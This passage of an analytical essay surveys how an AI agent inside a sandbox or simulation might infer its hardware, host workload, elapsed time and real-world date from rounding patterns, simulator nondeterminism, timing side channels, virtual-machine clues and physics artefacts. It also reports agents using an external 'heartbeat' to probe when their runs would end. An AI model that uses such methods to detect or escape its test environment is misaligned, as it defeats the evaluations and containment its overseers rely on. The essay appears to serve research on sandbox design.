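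One of the two methods uses border inputs, which lie almost exactly between two possible answers. The testers adjust an image until the same neural network labels it, for example, a cat on one machine and a dog on the other, so the label is enough to tell the machines apart. Schlögl and colleagues had earlier distinguished four CPU models this way.

The other method needs no specially adjusted inputs. It uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible answer. For language models, the testers asked for lists of random words, recorded the highest scores for each word, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the bit patterns each machine produced.

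When the testers knew the model and could run it themselves, they identified the platform with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. The lowest figure comes from a test with 18 combinations of three GPUs, two number formats and three versions of the code for attention, the step in which a language model relates words to one another. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The classifier was always right on the nine bfloat16 combinations but averaged about 68% on the nine half-precision ones. In a more realistic test, with commercial-style serving software on rented GPUs, it was right 99.1% of the time across 16 combinations.

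Both methods gave the same results for Nvidia's Quadro RTX 8000 and GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, so they couldn't tell the two cards apart. The cards belong to the same generation and have similar numbers of tensor cores. Border inputs also couldn't distinguish versions of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming software, on the same card. The number of requests that the GPU processes together also changes the digits, so the testers had to match it, and other users' requests could spoil the comparison.

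The results for unknown models are much weaker. Accuracy was up to three times that of guessing according to the paper's abstract, but three to five times according to a later passage. For language models, it ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, where guessing would give 25%. These tests only involved identifying which number format a model used, so they don't show that anyone can recognise a GPU through a model they have never run.

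### The library's part in the fingerprint

Khattak and Mikaitis found that the tensor cores of the A100 and L40S do identical arithmetic on bfloat16 inputs, yet Zhang and colleagues' classifier separated the two GPUs perfectly in that format. Much of the difference probably comes from the software. A tensor core adds only a few products per step, and a library's code determines how to divide a long sum into steps and combine the partial results. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes software selecting different GPU programs for the same matrix multiplication on two GPUs, to suit each one's features.

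As an example of hardware differences, Badash and colleagues multiply the lists (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) term by term and add the products. They report a total of 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. But under Khattak and Mikaitis's model, the A100's tensor core would also return 0, because it would cut off both small products when it lined them up with 65,504. Badash and colleagues also found that the two generations have the same structure. The 0.0020 may instead have come from software that added the numbers in a different order.

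*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a library's choices. It examines cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed-source library for matrix arithmetic, whose method depends on the GPU and the size of the matrices. One test, which resembles FPRev, puts a tiny number at the start of a list of zeros and moves 1024 and −1024 along the list as a neighbouring pair. The tiny number disappears if the pair falls in the same block as it, but survives if the whole pair falls in a later block, because the pair cancels there. The test showed that cuBLAS used three blocks of 192 for one sum of 576 products on a GB300, a recent Nvidia system.

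Yang and colleagues reconstructed these rules for three GPU systems and two generations of the library, with a separate table for each combination. On a GB300, their program matched cuBLAS bit for bit on all but 60 of 110,813 randomly chosen matrix sizes. The exceptions came from a cuBLAS bug that left out the end of some very long sums.

Wherever two tables differ, the order of addition could reveal the library's generation as well as the GPU. An agent that knew when Nvidia released that generation could then work out the earliest possible date of the run. A bug that drops the end of a sum would be an even better clue, at least until Nvidia fixes it. An agent that saw only totals would have a harder job than Yang and colleagues, who also used a profiler (a tool that records which programs the GPU runs) and queried the library's own method for choosing between algorithms.

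### What an agent would need

To repeat these tests, an agent needs some control over the input numbers, a precise enough view of the results, and a record of how known machines behave. With more control over the inputs, it can use less precise results. FPRev's totals are small whole numbers, so they would be unchanged even if the simulation rounded every observation to the nearest integer. Border inputs also work with coarse observations, because they turn a difference in the last digits into a different label. An agent that can't choose its numbers has to see the lowest digits, and usually many of them.

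In a physics simulation, a rounding difference might become visible without the agent doing anything. If a ball lands almost exactly on the edge of a step, a difference in the last digit could decide which way it falls. But the agent would see only one outcome, and to interpret it, the agent would have to know what would have happened on another machine.

The same problem arises with a summation tree. If an agent finds nine branches at each junction, it can infer that its machine probably adds eight products to a running total in one step. To name the processor, it also needs a catalogue that links such trees to products, and even then it can only narrow the choice to the A100 and other GPUs with the same arithmetic.

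Part of that catalogue is public for matrix units. Khattak and Mikaitis have published their tables and software models, so these could be in a language model's training data, and an agent with internet access could look them up. An agent that recognised only that it was running on a tensor core would still know that the year was 2017 or later, because Nvidia introduced them with the V100 that year.

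A catalogue for the logit method is much harder to obtain. Zhang and colleagues needed about 60,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of responses for each combination, from the same model under the same conditions. They assumed that a tester could rent every candidate GPU, which an agent in a sandbox can't do. In principle, the agent could calculate the reference results, since Badash and colleagues' software imitates Nvidia's matrix units on an ordinary processor. But they have tested it only on matrix multiplication and have not yet built it into a complete model. A classifier is also limited to the machines in its training data, so it would mislabel an unfamiliar GPU as one of those.

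Even a perfect match doesn't prove the agent is running on that machine. If an ordinary processor can reproduce an A100's matrix arithmetic bit for bit, the host could use one to give the agent false evidence that it is running on an A100. The imitation would be slow, but an agent without a clock couldn't notice. This is a practical version of davidad's point that a function has the same value no matter what computes it.

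### What each kind of agent could do

Human researchers ran all of these tests. They knew which machines they were comparing, could repeat a test whenever they liked, and in most cases had direct access to the hardware. An agent may have none of these advantages.

The Go1 policy can't run any of the tests because it can't choose what the host calculates, and training on a single A100 gives it no other machine to compare with. The GPU may still affect the policy's own calculations. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* describes cases in which one model labels the same input differently solely because of the hardware. In the same way, a policy might place a foot slightly differently on another GPU without learning anything about the hardware.

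A language model without tools might have memorized the published tables, but it has no way to measure rounding errors to compare with them. If asked for the sum of 0.5, 512 and 512.5, it answers using arithmetic it learned in training, and the GPU never directly adds those three numbers. The model also normally receives only the words chosen so far, not its logits. A customer whose service returns logits can therefore observe the model's rounding errors better than the model can.

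A coding agent could run FPRev quickly, but it might not be testing the hardware that runs its language model. The OpenClaw agent in AISI's experiment reached its language models through relays to other computers. A rounding test inside that sandbox would have examined the processor that ran the agent's commands and given no information about the GPUs that ran the models.

An agent could often learn the processor's name more quickly by asking the operating system. Rounding tests are more useful if the operators have hidden that name or replaced it with a false one. For example, if the system reports an A100 but half-precision matrix multiplication gives a tree with 17 branches, the agent has good reason to doubt the report. To prevent this, the operators would also have to disguise the arithmetic or make it identical on every machine.

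## How the machine's workload shows up inside the simulation

The processor's workload can affect what happens in a simulation, even though disguised arithmetic could hide the processor's model. FPRev can reconstruct the order of additions only if a machine uses the same order on every run, and many simulators vary it. The same program can then produce different events each time it runs on the same computer, and other programs on that computer can make the differences larger.

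### How a busy processor changes a simulated event

Game engines are a good example of how a machine's workload can affect a simulation, because driving researchers use them as simulators even though their makers prioritize speed over repeatability. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews the possible causes of unrepeatable results.

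A simulator usually divides its work among threads, sequences of instructions that the processor can run side by side. When there are more threads than processor cores, the operating system chooses which to run next, and other programs competing for the cores can change the order in which the simulator's threads finish. If several threads each calculate one force on a simulated crate and add it to a shared total when they finish, the rounded total can depend on that order. Order can matter even without rounding, for example when one thread moves a car while another checks whether the car has hit anything.

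The length of the time step can also depend on the load. Many games set each step to the time the computer took to produce the previous frame, so that the game keeps pace with the player on any machine. A slower machine takes fewer, longer steps, and the physics comes out differently. A common method updates an object's speed at each step and then uses the new speed to update its position. If it divides a one-second fall from rest into n equal steps, the object falls

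4.9 × (1 + 1/n) metres

At 60 steps per second that is 4.98 metres, and at 20 steps per second it is about 5.15 metres. The 16 cm difference comes entirely from the speed of the machine.

Some engines calculate several physics updates for each frame, and fewer may fit when other programs use processor time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 10 cm between updates 5 milliseconds apart. If only one update fits into a 20-millisecond frame, the car moves 40 cm and may be well inside a wall before the engine detects the collision.

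### The CARLA experiment

Chance and colleagues then measured the effect of load in CARLA 0.9.6, an open-source driving simulator, running on the Unreal 4.22 game engine. They fixed the time step at 0.05 seconds, so variable steps can't explain their results. They also tested the computer's memory for faults and found none.

They set up six scenes at a T-junction, in which vehicles and pedestrians followed fixed routes and either collided or passed each other. While the scenes ran, other programs kept the processor and the GPU busy, at levels from 0 to 95%. The researchers repeated each test 1,000 times and recorded every position at intervals of a tenth of a simulated second. For each moment they calculated the standard deviation of each actor's position across the repeats, and they reported the largest value. Individual runs could therefore stray further than these figures:

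| Scene | Worst deviation at any load, whole run | Worst deviation at up to 75% load, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles pass | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, one vehicle hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² m |
| Two pedestrians pass | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ m | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ m |
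| Two pedestrians collide | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ m | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ m |

Repeated runs of the pedestrian-only scenes differed by much less than the width of an atom at every load. The two vehicle scenes without a collision varied by more than 1 cm, the researchers' tolerance, only when the load rose above 75%. The two scenes in which a vehicle hit something exceeded that tolerance at every load. Much of the 59 cm therefore reflects the collision, which can amplify tiny differences. In that scene, the other vehicle's path also became erratic about five seconds later, although that vehicle had not hit anything.

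Large deviations could be rare. In initial tests, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm, so the researchers used many repeats and reported the worst case.

The researchers suspected that thread scheduling caused the variation but did not prove it. Giving the simulator priority over other programs considerably reduced the variation at 75% load, but it stayed above the level on an otherwise idle machine. Tying the simulator to one processor core reduced the variation by only 2%, and none of the engine's own settings for more repeatable behaviour helped much.

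### Newer simulators

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin tested a later version, CARLA 0.9.15, with a neural network driving one of the cars (*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*). All 220 scenarios diverged between runs, and 43.6% changed their outcome over ten runs, for example from a safe drive to a crash. In MetaDrive, a simpler driving simulator, only three of 1,000 scenarios changed their outcome.

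In 217 of the CARLA scenarios, the runs already differed within the first three observations, so most of the divergence began while the simulator was setting up the scene. Osikowicz and colleagues did not vary the machine's load, but they describe one way it could matter. A simulator may mistakenly schedule its threads by host time instead of simulated time. If a slow computer needs ten seconds to simulate one second and a fast one needs only two, the threads would run at different points in the simulated events.

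A driving program can also behave differently because its messages arrive at different times. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Apollo, a self-driving system whose parts send each other messages as they run. The part that plans the route always gives the same output for the same input, but in a real-time simulation it works from the latest messages it has received, and these vary with the speed of the other parts. Among 6,158 scenarios, 187 had a collision in some runs but not in others. In one scenario, the car avoided the crash in 16 of 20 runs.

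Simulators that run mainly on GPUs have the same problem. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared seven of them, including MuJoCo Playground, the package from the Go1 example, by simulating a steel ball rolling down a slope into a stack of 27 cubes. They ran 16 identical copies at once, repeated this ten times, and found significant differences both between runs and between copies within a run. ManiSkill and MJX seemed to repeat their results more closely, as the average gap between simulated and real cube positions varied by less than a thousandth of a centimetre for each.

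*PhysLDM* (2026) describes five simulations of a soft tennis racket falling to the ground, run on the same GPU from byte-identical inputs. The solver adds its numbers in a different order each time, and the racket's chaotic motion can turn the rounding differences into visibly different falls. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports that a fixed seed doesn't guarantee repeatable results in Isaac Gym, another GPU simulator, because the GPU may update environments while it is doing other work.

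None of these GPU tests shows that an agent could detect the load. If a racket falls differently every time even on an idle machine, an agent can learn about the load from those differences only if they grow or change pattern when the machine is busy. Only Chance and colleagues deliberately varied the load, and they used one computer and a version of CARLA that is now old.

### Other users' requests

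A language model's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Servers save time by processing requests in batches, whose size depends on traffic. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He traced most of the variation between answers to the same prompt to changes in batch size.

The ordinary GPU programs that produce a language model's answers don't have the problem engineers had often blamed for inconsistent results, which is threads finishing in an unpredictable order. When He repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU, every bit matched. The result for one row changed only when the GPU multiplied that row together with others. With a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for its own share of the requests. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among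 several cores and combine the parts. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

To measure this effect, Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The software always chose the highest-scoring token, so there was no deliberate randomness. The model still produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With GPU programs that do the arithmetic in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence that changes in that order had caused the differences.

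LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation. The differences can also affect answer quality. Yang and colleagues cite measurements in which one model's accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points with batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation, although this doesn't show how much was due to batch size alone.

Thinking Machines Lab notes that the server is deterministic if every user's request counts as an input, and that no information leaks from one request into another. Noninterference is a stricter standard, under which other users interfere with an answer if their requests change it, even if none of the content of those requests reaches it.

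The Feynman test gives a rough upper limit on what an answer could reveal about traffic. One of 80 possible answers can carry at most 6.3 bits (log₂ 80), and these would reflect a mixture of all the batch sizes during the thousand tokens. The choice between "Queens" and "New York City" carries only about 0.07 bits on average, because nearly every answer contained "Queens". To decode any of this, the model would need information about which answer goes with which batch size. But it has only the answer it is writing, so after writing "New York City" it cannot determine that "Queens" was more common. In ordinary use, software often picks tokens partly at random, which would hide the effect further.

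### Why one run is not enough

The researchers in these studies could restart a scene and compare the results, but an agent inside the scene sees it only once and has no baseline. If a car stops 30 cm past a line, the agent can't tell whether the cause was a heavy load on the host machine, the car's brakes, or the way the programmer wrote the scene.

Even people with full control of the simulator need repeated runs to measure a setting's effect. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) explains that in CARLA such effects can only be studied statistically, over many runs.

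A single run usually tells the agent little about how busy the machine is. Suppose a car strays by more than 10 cm in 0.3% of crossings on an idle machine, as in Chance and colleagues' initial tests, and in 3% on a busy one, a figure chosen here for illustration. One normal crossing then raises the odds that the machine is idle by a factor of only 1.03 (99.7 ÷ 97), and a hundred raise them by a factor of about 16. A single stray raises the odds that the machine is busy by a factor of 10, but the agent can use this evidence only if it knows where the car should have gone.

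The agent also needs the crossings to be comparable. Chance and colleagues used fixed routes and no self-driving car to ensure this. An agent that drives will rarely approach a junction twice at exactly the same speed, and variations in its own driving could easily have a larger effect than the load. Repeating the crossings also takes time on the host. The CARLA scenarios in the causal inference study lasted about 13 minutes each, so a hundred runs would take nearly 22 hours, and the load would probably change during that time.

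An agent with an accurate model of the undisturbed physics could do without the repeats. In a simulator with variable time steps, an agent that knew the formula for falling objects could drop a ball, measure the fall and work out the number of steps. If the ball fell 5.15 metres in one simulated second, the simulator took about 20 steps in that second. The agent would still need to know the machine's normal speed to tell whether the machine was busy, but it could watch for changes between drops.

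This approach works much less well for rounding differences in chaotic motion. A difference has to double about 40 times to grow from 10⁻¹³ metres to 10 cm. If the agent knows the starting positions only to a tenth of a millimetre, its own error reaches 10 cm after ten doublings, so its prediction is useless by the time the rounding difference is large enough to see. An agent that could save the exact state of its world and replay it would avoid this problem, but it would then be repeating the experiment much as the researchers did.

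### What an agent could learn about the load

None of these studies had an agent try to infer the machine's workload, so the conclusions here are inferred from their measurements. Most realistically, an agent could tell roughly whether the machine is busy or idle. In CARLA 0.9.6, it would probably do this by noticing that the load had risen above about 75%, and only from vehicle movements without collisions. If busy and idle were equally likely, even a perfect judgement would give only one bit of information.

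The agent could also mistake the load from its own simulation for the load from other programs. A street full of cars takes more work to simulate than an empty one, so to detect other programs, the agent would have to compare equally demanding scenes. It would also have to exclude differences that arise at the start of the run, which Osikowicz and colleagues found in nearly every CARLA scenario.

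With many such comparisons, the agent might find regular peaks in a simulation that ran for weeks, because office workers and researchers tend to use shared computers more during the day. In a simulator with fixed steps, the agent would not know how long a cycle lasted in host time. But a pattern of five busy cycles followed by two quiet ones would suggest a working week to an agent that had read about human calendars. From that it could estimate how much simulated time passes in a real day. This estimate would require a steady simulation speed, a strong effect of load and thousands of comparable events, and nobody has shown that these conditions occur together.

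The Go1 policy, which has no memory of its own, could not do any of this. The random pushes and sensor noise in its training may also be far larger than rounding differences. A language model that can send the same prompt to another model many times is in a better position, because repeated prompts provide comparable situations. If the other model ran without deliberate randomness, a change in the mix of answers might indicate a change in traffic on that model's server, which may have no connection to the machine running the agent's simulation.

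A coding agent could usually learn the machine's workload more easily, because operating systems report how busy the processor is unless the sandbox hides the figures.

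## What timing reveals, and why the agent needs a clock

If the sandbox hides those figures, a program can still judge how busy the machine is by timing its own work. If a calculation that normally takes two seconds takes three, it probably had to share the processor. But the program needs a clock to measure this, and many simulated agents don't have a suitable one.

### A duration compares two processes

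To measure a duration, an observer counts the steps of one process while another process runs. Suppose process A advances r_A steps per second of host time and process B advances r_B. An observer who counts both over the same interval learns only the ratio of their rates:

n_A ÷ n_B = r_A ÷ r_B

If the host slows down and both rates halve, their ratio stays the same. An operator could pause a whole simulation on Friday evening and resume it on Monday morning, and the agent would not notice the gap, because its memory, its surroundings and every clock in its world would continue from where they stopped.

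Suppose a language model drives a simulated car at 20 metres per second, in a simulator that keeps running while the model thinks. The model writes 200 tokens and finds that the car has moved 40 metres, so it can infer that it writes 100 tokens per simulated second. If the simulation runs at half speed, the real figure is 50 tokens per second, but the model can't tell this from the scene. Many training simulators wait for the agent's next action before they advance. The car then moves the same distance however long the model thinks, so the model learns nothing about its own speed.

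Simulated time is a poor clock for measuring the host, because the program that does the work also advances the clock. An agent can get host time from a timestamp or the operating system. Otherwise it has to improvise a clock from any process it can observe that advances independently of the work it wants to time, such as another running task or messages arriving over a network. A pendulum in the simulated world doesn't work, because it slows down with the rest of the simulation.

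In a game engine with variable time steps, an agent can use a falling object as an improvised clock, because the fall roughly follows host time, while the agent can count frames by counting its own actions.

### What ordinary programs have learned from timing

Most programs can read a clock, and security researchers have found many uses for one. The Spectre attack, for example, depends on timing memory reads. *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, 2007) surveys what programs can detect from inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer complete enough to run an operating system. A program called a monitor shares the real hardware among the virtual machines.

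A program that times its memory accesses could work out which regions the monitor protects. The monitor has to step in when a program touches one of these regions, which include the monitor's own memory, and such an access can take about a thousand times as long as a normal one.

Virtual devices can also be suspiciously fast. Reading a value from a real device might take a hundred processor cycles, whereas reading it from a virtual one might take one because the value is already in the processor's cache. The virtual device's read times may also vary more.

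An agent can find some clues without a clock. Processors keep a small table of recently used memory addresses, and the monitor takes up some of the entries. Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a program that measured the space left in this table from the values it read back, without timing anything. The program needed control over how the operating system arranges memory, which an ordinary sandbox doesn't allow. Other clues require no measurement. One popular product always imitated the same Intel motherboard from the 1990s, even when the virtual machine also appeared to have two much newer AMD processors.

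### Why a virtual machine is hard to disguise

A monitor could slow the clock it presents to the programs inside a virtual machine to hide its delays. But a program can detect the delays without that clock by comparing the speeds of two operations, only one of which requires the monitor to intervene. That operation is slower relative to the other on a virtual machine than it would be on real hardware.

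To hide this, the monitor would have to adjust the speed of every operation relative to all the others. Doing that completely would mean simulating the whole computer cycle by cycle. Garfinkel and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 25,000 times for such simulators, so one second of the simulated machine's work takes nearly seven hours. Emulators that reproduce only the machine's logical behaviour are about ten times slower than real hardware.

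A network connection exposes even the perfect imitation, because messages from outside arrive at a pace the monitor doesn't set. The more time the monitor spends on the imitation, the easier the timing mismatch is to detect. Garfinkel and colleagues conclude that a virtual machine indistinguishable from real hardware is "fundamentally infeasible".

Their argument is convincing for a virtual machine that has to be fast and connected to a network, but a simulated environment can be slow and isolated. An agent with no network, no parallel tasks and no clock has no timings to compare, so it would not notice even a 25,000-fold slowdown. These are much the same restrictions davidad proposed for his sandbox. Most simulators also don't need to imitate real hardware, because the agent sees a road or a virtual floor, not a computer.

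Detecting a virtual machine also gives an agent little information if most machines are virtual. Garfinkel and colleagues expected virtual machines to become so common that malware that avoided them would miss many valuable targets. If 90% of the machines an agent might be on are virtual, learning that its own is virtual gives it only 0.15 bits of information (log₂ (1 ÷ 0.9)). The OpenClaw agent in AISI's sandbox learned far more from hardware identifiers and version strings.

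### Recognising a computer by its clock

Timing can also reveal facts about a particular physical machine and the room it is in. *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting* (Kohno, Broido and Claffy, 2005) showed that an observer on the internet could use the speed of a computer's clock to help identify the computer. All computer clocks run slightly fast or slow. Engineers measure this error, called skew, in parts per million (ppm). A clock that is 1 ppm fast gains about 0.09 seconds a day.

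Many computers put a timestamp in the messages they send. The observer compares these timestamps with its own clock:

offset = time elapsed on the sender's clock − time elapsed on the observer's clock

The skew is the rate at which the offset grows. A clock that runs 40 ppm fast, for instance, gains 144 milliseconds in an hour. Network delays can only make a message late, so the researchers drew a line along the upper edge of the measured offsets and took its slope as the skew.

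Researchers monitored 69 apparently identical PCs in a university laboratory for 38 days. The PCs' clock skews ranged from −5.94 to 49.28 ppm, and the highest and lowest daily estimates for a single machine differed by only 0.71 ppm on average. Some machines were still too similar to tell apart. A laptop's skew stayed within 0.67 ppm when the researchers connected it from homes, a campus and a public library, on both coasts of North America.

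Kohno and colleagues estimated from a two-hour recording of internet traffic that clock skew gives at least six bits of information about a computer's identity. Six bits would narrow a million computers down to about 15,600, which is useful alongside other evidence but not enough to identify a single computer. A later study, *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification*, concluded that the distribution of skews in real networks makes precise identification hard or even impossible.

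Virtual machines also stood out in these measurements. The clocks of five virtual machines on one PC drifted unsteadily, by more than 400 ppm (over half a minute a day). In another test, a program imitated 200 separate computers, but all their clocks kept nearly the same time, which showed they were one machine.

### From temperature to location

A clock's speed also depends slightly on its temperature, and a computer heats up when it works. *Hot or Not* (Murdoch, 2006) uses this effect to find websites that conceal their location behind Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Murdoch alternated between repeatedly downloading a file from a test server through a private copy of Tor for two hours and leaving the server idle for two hours. Another computer contacted the server directly and recorded the server's timestamps.

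The server's temperature changed by 1 to 1.5 °C. In the two runs Murdoch plotted, its clock speed changed by about 0.3 ppm, or roughly 2 milliseconds over two hours. This was enough for the observer to see when the server was busy, and he estimated that the method could carry 2 to 8 bits per hour. An attacker could use it to check which of several thousand known computers hosted the hidden website.

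Heat can reveal activity even when the software is designed to hide it. Programs that share a processor can estimate each other's workload from how much processing time they get, and operators can prevent this by giving each program a fixed share. But when a program leaves its share unused, the processor cools, which changes the clock's speed. The system then satisfies noninterference in theory but not on the physical machine. The effect may also reach neighbouring computers. Murdoch cites a 3 °C rise in a rack-mounted computer caused by work on the one next to it, and he used an outside heat source to confirm that an observer could detect a change of that size.

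Murdoch also proposed estimating a computer's location from its daily temperature pattern. The warmest time of day would indicate local time and therefore longitude, and seasonal changes in the length of the day would indicate latitude. He did not test this, although his measurements did show when someone had left open a door to a cooler corridor. The method would be crude, because an error of one hour in the warmest time shifts the estimate by 15 degrees of longitude, or about 1,670 kilometres at the equator, and air conditioning could distort or hide the pattern. Zander and Murdoch's follow-up paper, *An Improved Clock-skew Measurement Technique for Revealing Hidden Services*, identifies irregular network delays and the rounding of timestamps as the main sources of noise.

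Both studies compared two clocks from outside the target computers, which received no information about themselves. An agent that could read only its host's clock could not detect that clock's drift either, because it would have no second clock to compare it with.

An agent with a network connection could in principle compare its host's clock with a distant computer's from inside the simulation. In one test, Murdoch heated the measuring computer by 5 °C by running heavy calculations on it, and a distant computer's clock appeared to change speed. He also suggested comparing two crystals in the same PC, such as those of the system clock and the sound card. Few simulated agents have access to a network or to two such crystals, and an agent with a network connection could usually find its location more easily from its internet address.

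### How time reaches a language model

A language model calculates each token from the list of tokens before it. The software then adds the new token to the list and repeats the calculation. The duration of the calculation isn't an input, so the model receives the same list whether a token took a millisecond or a second.

Garikaparthi (2026) writes in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model learns from training how long people take over various tasks, and that a prompt can include the current time. But the model can't observe its own speed or how long it has been writing. For example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on an A100, 20 seconds on a consumer GPU, and 8 seconds through a remote service with network delay.

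The model can still count tokens, much as the Go1 policy could in principle count control steps. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, propose that models use text length as a rough clock:

time elapsed = number of tokens × seconds per token

Wang and colleagues showed six models pairs of chatbot answers, told them that both answers came from the same system at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer to write. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time, and 93% to 100% of the time when the prompt included the token counts. Because the speed was constant, a model only had to judge which text was longer, though the paper concludes that language models can perceive the passage of time. Real speeds vary with the hardware and the number of other users, and a model can't work out how long each token takes without a separate clock.

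### Can models judge elapsed time?

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 short tasks and asked how long each would take. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. The paper's abstract describes overestimates of four to seven times as the general result, but the two smaller open models usually guessed too low, and their guesses had no significant relation to the real durations. Estimates made after the tasks were not much better. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and 30 seconds for jobs that had taken ten minutes.

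Newer models do much better when they have a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, its GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in 4%. All three could check the time, but only by calling a tool. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one difficult question, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and answered after 15 minutes.

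In another test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents how long a finished task had taken. With the full record of its work, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the record, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and to about 2.6 for Astra and Fable. That version also left out the models' hidden reasoning, whose length might have helped them estimate the time. This may explain why most of Sol's and Astra's error came from exam questions, which leave little in the record besides reasoning. Without those questions, the factors were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable.

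The results suggest that agents reconstruct elapsed time from evidence in their records. Every record the researchers examined contained clues such as log timestamps or the durations of tool calls, and many agents searched for them. In an earlier trial with one coding tool, the number of visible events also had a correlation of 0.91 with running time.

Agents may also look for a clock outside their sandbox. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. The heartbeat served as an improvised clock, but it required access to something outside the sandbox.

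A model that knows the time may not use it well. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents knew when to look up information again because it might be out of date. Without timestamps, the agents matched human preferences about 50% of the time, as random guessing would. With timestamps, even the best model matched them less than 65% of the time. The test measures judgement about stale information as well as awareness of time, and the models tested are now old.

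How the time is presented can matter too. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that negotiating agents almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns, and that under real-time limits they often did much better if the prompt showed the time left. *ChronoState* (2026) supplies elapsed time through an input separate from the prompt, but the surrounding system still has to measure that time.

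A model with a timestamp before and after its answer could estimate its speed, and from that, its hardware. This would be weak evidence. In Garikaparthi's example, a delay of 8 seconds could mean a slow GPU or a fast one behind a slow network. Speed is also hard to interpret because some companies sell the same model at several speeds. A single timestamp is more useful than a duration for learning about the outside world, because it gives the date.

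The date may be false, however, since whoever writes the prompt can put any timestamp in it. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the longer of two answers had timestamps showing that it took less time. The two models trained for extended reasoning relied on the timestamps in at least 98% of cases.

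## What flaws in the simulated physics give away

An agent can't check a timestamp that someone else wrote, but it can watch how things move in its own world. A physics simulator only approximates the laws of motion, and an agent may be able to measure the resulting errors in simulated events without a clock. Most of these errors come from the program, so they are clues to its design, and even davidad's fully deterministic sandbox would not remove them.

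### Where simulated physics goes wrong

Many errors come from the time step. A program jumps from one moment to the next and approximates what happens in between, for example by holding velocity constant. A fast object, like the car in the game-engine example, can pass through a wall thinner than the distance it moves in one step.

Programs that simulate heat, fluids or fields also often divide space into a grid of cells. Suppose a disturbance on a flat square grid can pass only between cells that share an edge, one cell per step. It needs two steps to reach a diagonal neighbour, so it travels along the diagonal at about 71% (√2 ÷ 2) of its speed along the grid lines. A ripple would spread as a diamond instead of a circle.

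Computers store numbers with limited range and precision. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring positions are 0.12 micrometres apart when an object is between one and two metres from the origin of the coordinate system. The gap doubles each time the distance doubles, so it is about a millimetre between 8,192 and 16,384 metres. A slow object far from the origin may therefore move in visible jerks.

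Game programmers often save work by computing detail only where a player can see it. Distant objects get simpler shapes, and a leaf floating down a river may stop while nobody is looking. Many engines let colliding objects overlap slightly and then push them apart, so a deep overlap can produce a violent push. Programmers also write exceptions by hand, such as a speed limit or a rule that deletes anything that falls through the floor.

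### Measuring the time step with a spring

An agent could work out the size of the time step from a weight that bounces on a frictionless spring. Let x be the weight's position, v its velocity and ω its angular frequency, so that one full swing takes 2π ÷ ω units of simulated time. The simplest stepping rule, explicit Euler, calculates both new values from the old ones:

new x = x + v Δt

new v = v − ω² x Δt

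In exact physics, v² + ω²x² never changes, because it is proportional to the energy. With the new values from Euler's rule, the mixed terms cancel and leave

(new v)² + ω² (new x)² = (1 + ω²Δt²) × (v² + ω²x²)

The energy therefore grows by a factor of 1 + ω²Δt² at every step, as *Numerical Cosmology* (2025) also notes, and the amplitude grows by the square root of that factor. With ω = 1 and Δt = 0.01, the amplitude grows by 0.005% per step and is about 5.1% larger after 1,000 steps (1.0001⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1.051).

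An agent that saw every step could simply count the steps in a swing. But many simulators advance the physics several times between observations, as *mjlab* does, and then the growth reveals something the agent can't count. If G is the factor by which the amplitude grows in one swing, then to a good approximation

steps per swing = 2π² ÷ ln G

In this example, the amplitude grows by about 3.2% per swing, which implies roughly 628 physics steps per swing. If the agent receives 100 observations per swing, it can infer that the program takes about six physics steps between observations. The agent can't infer the host's speed from this number because it is a ratio within the simulation.

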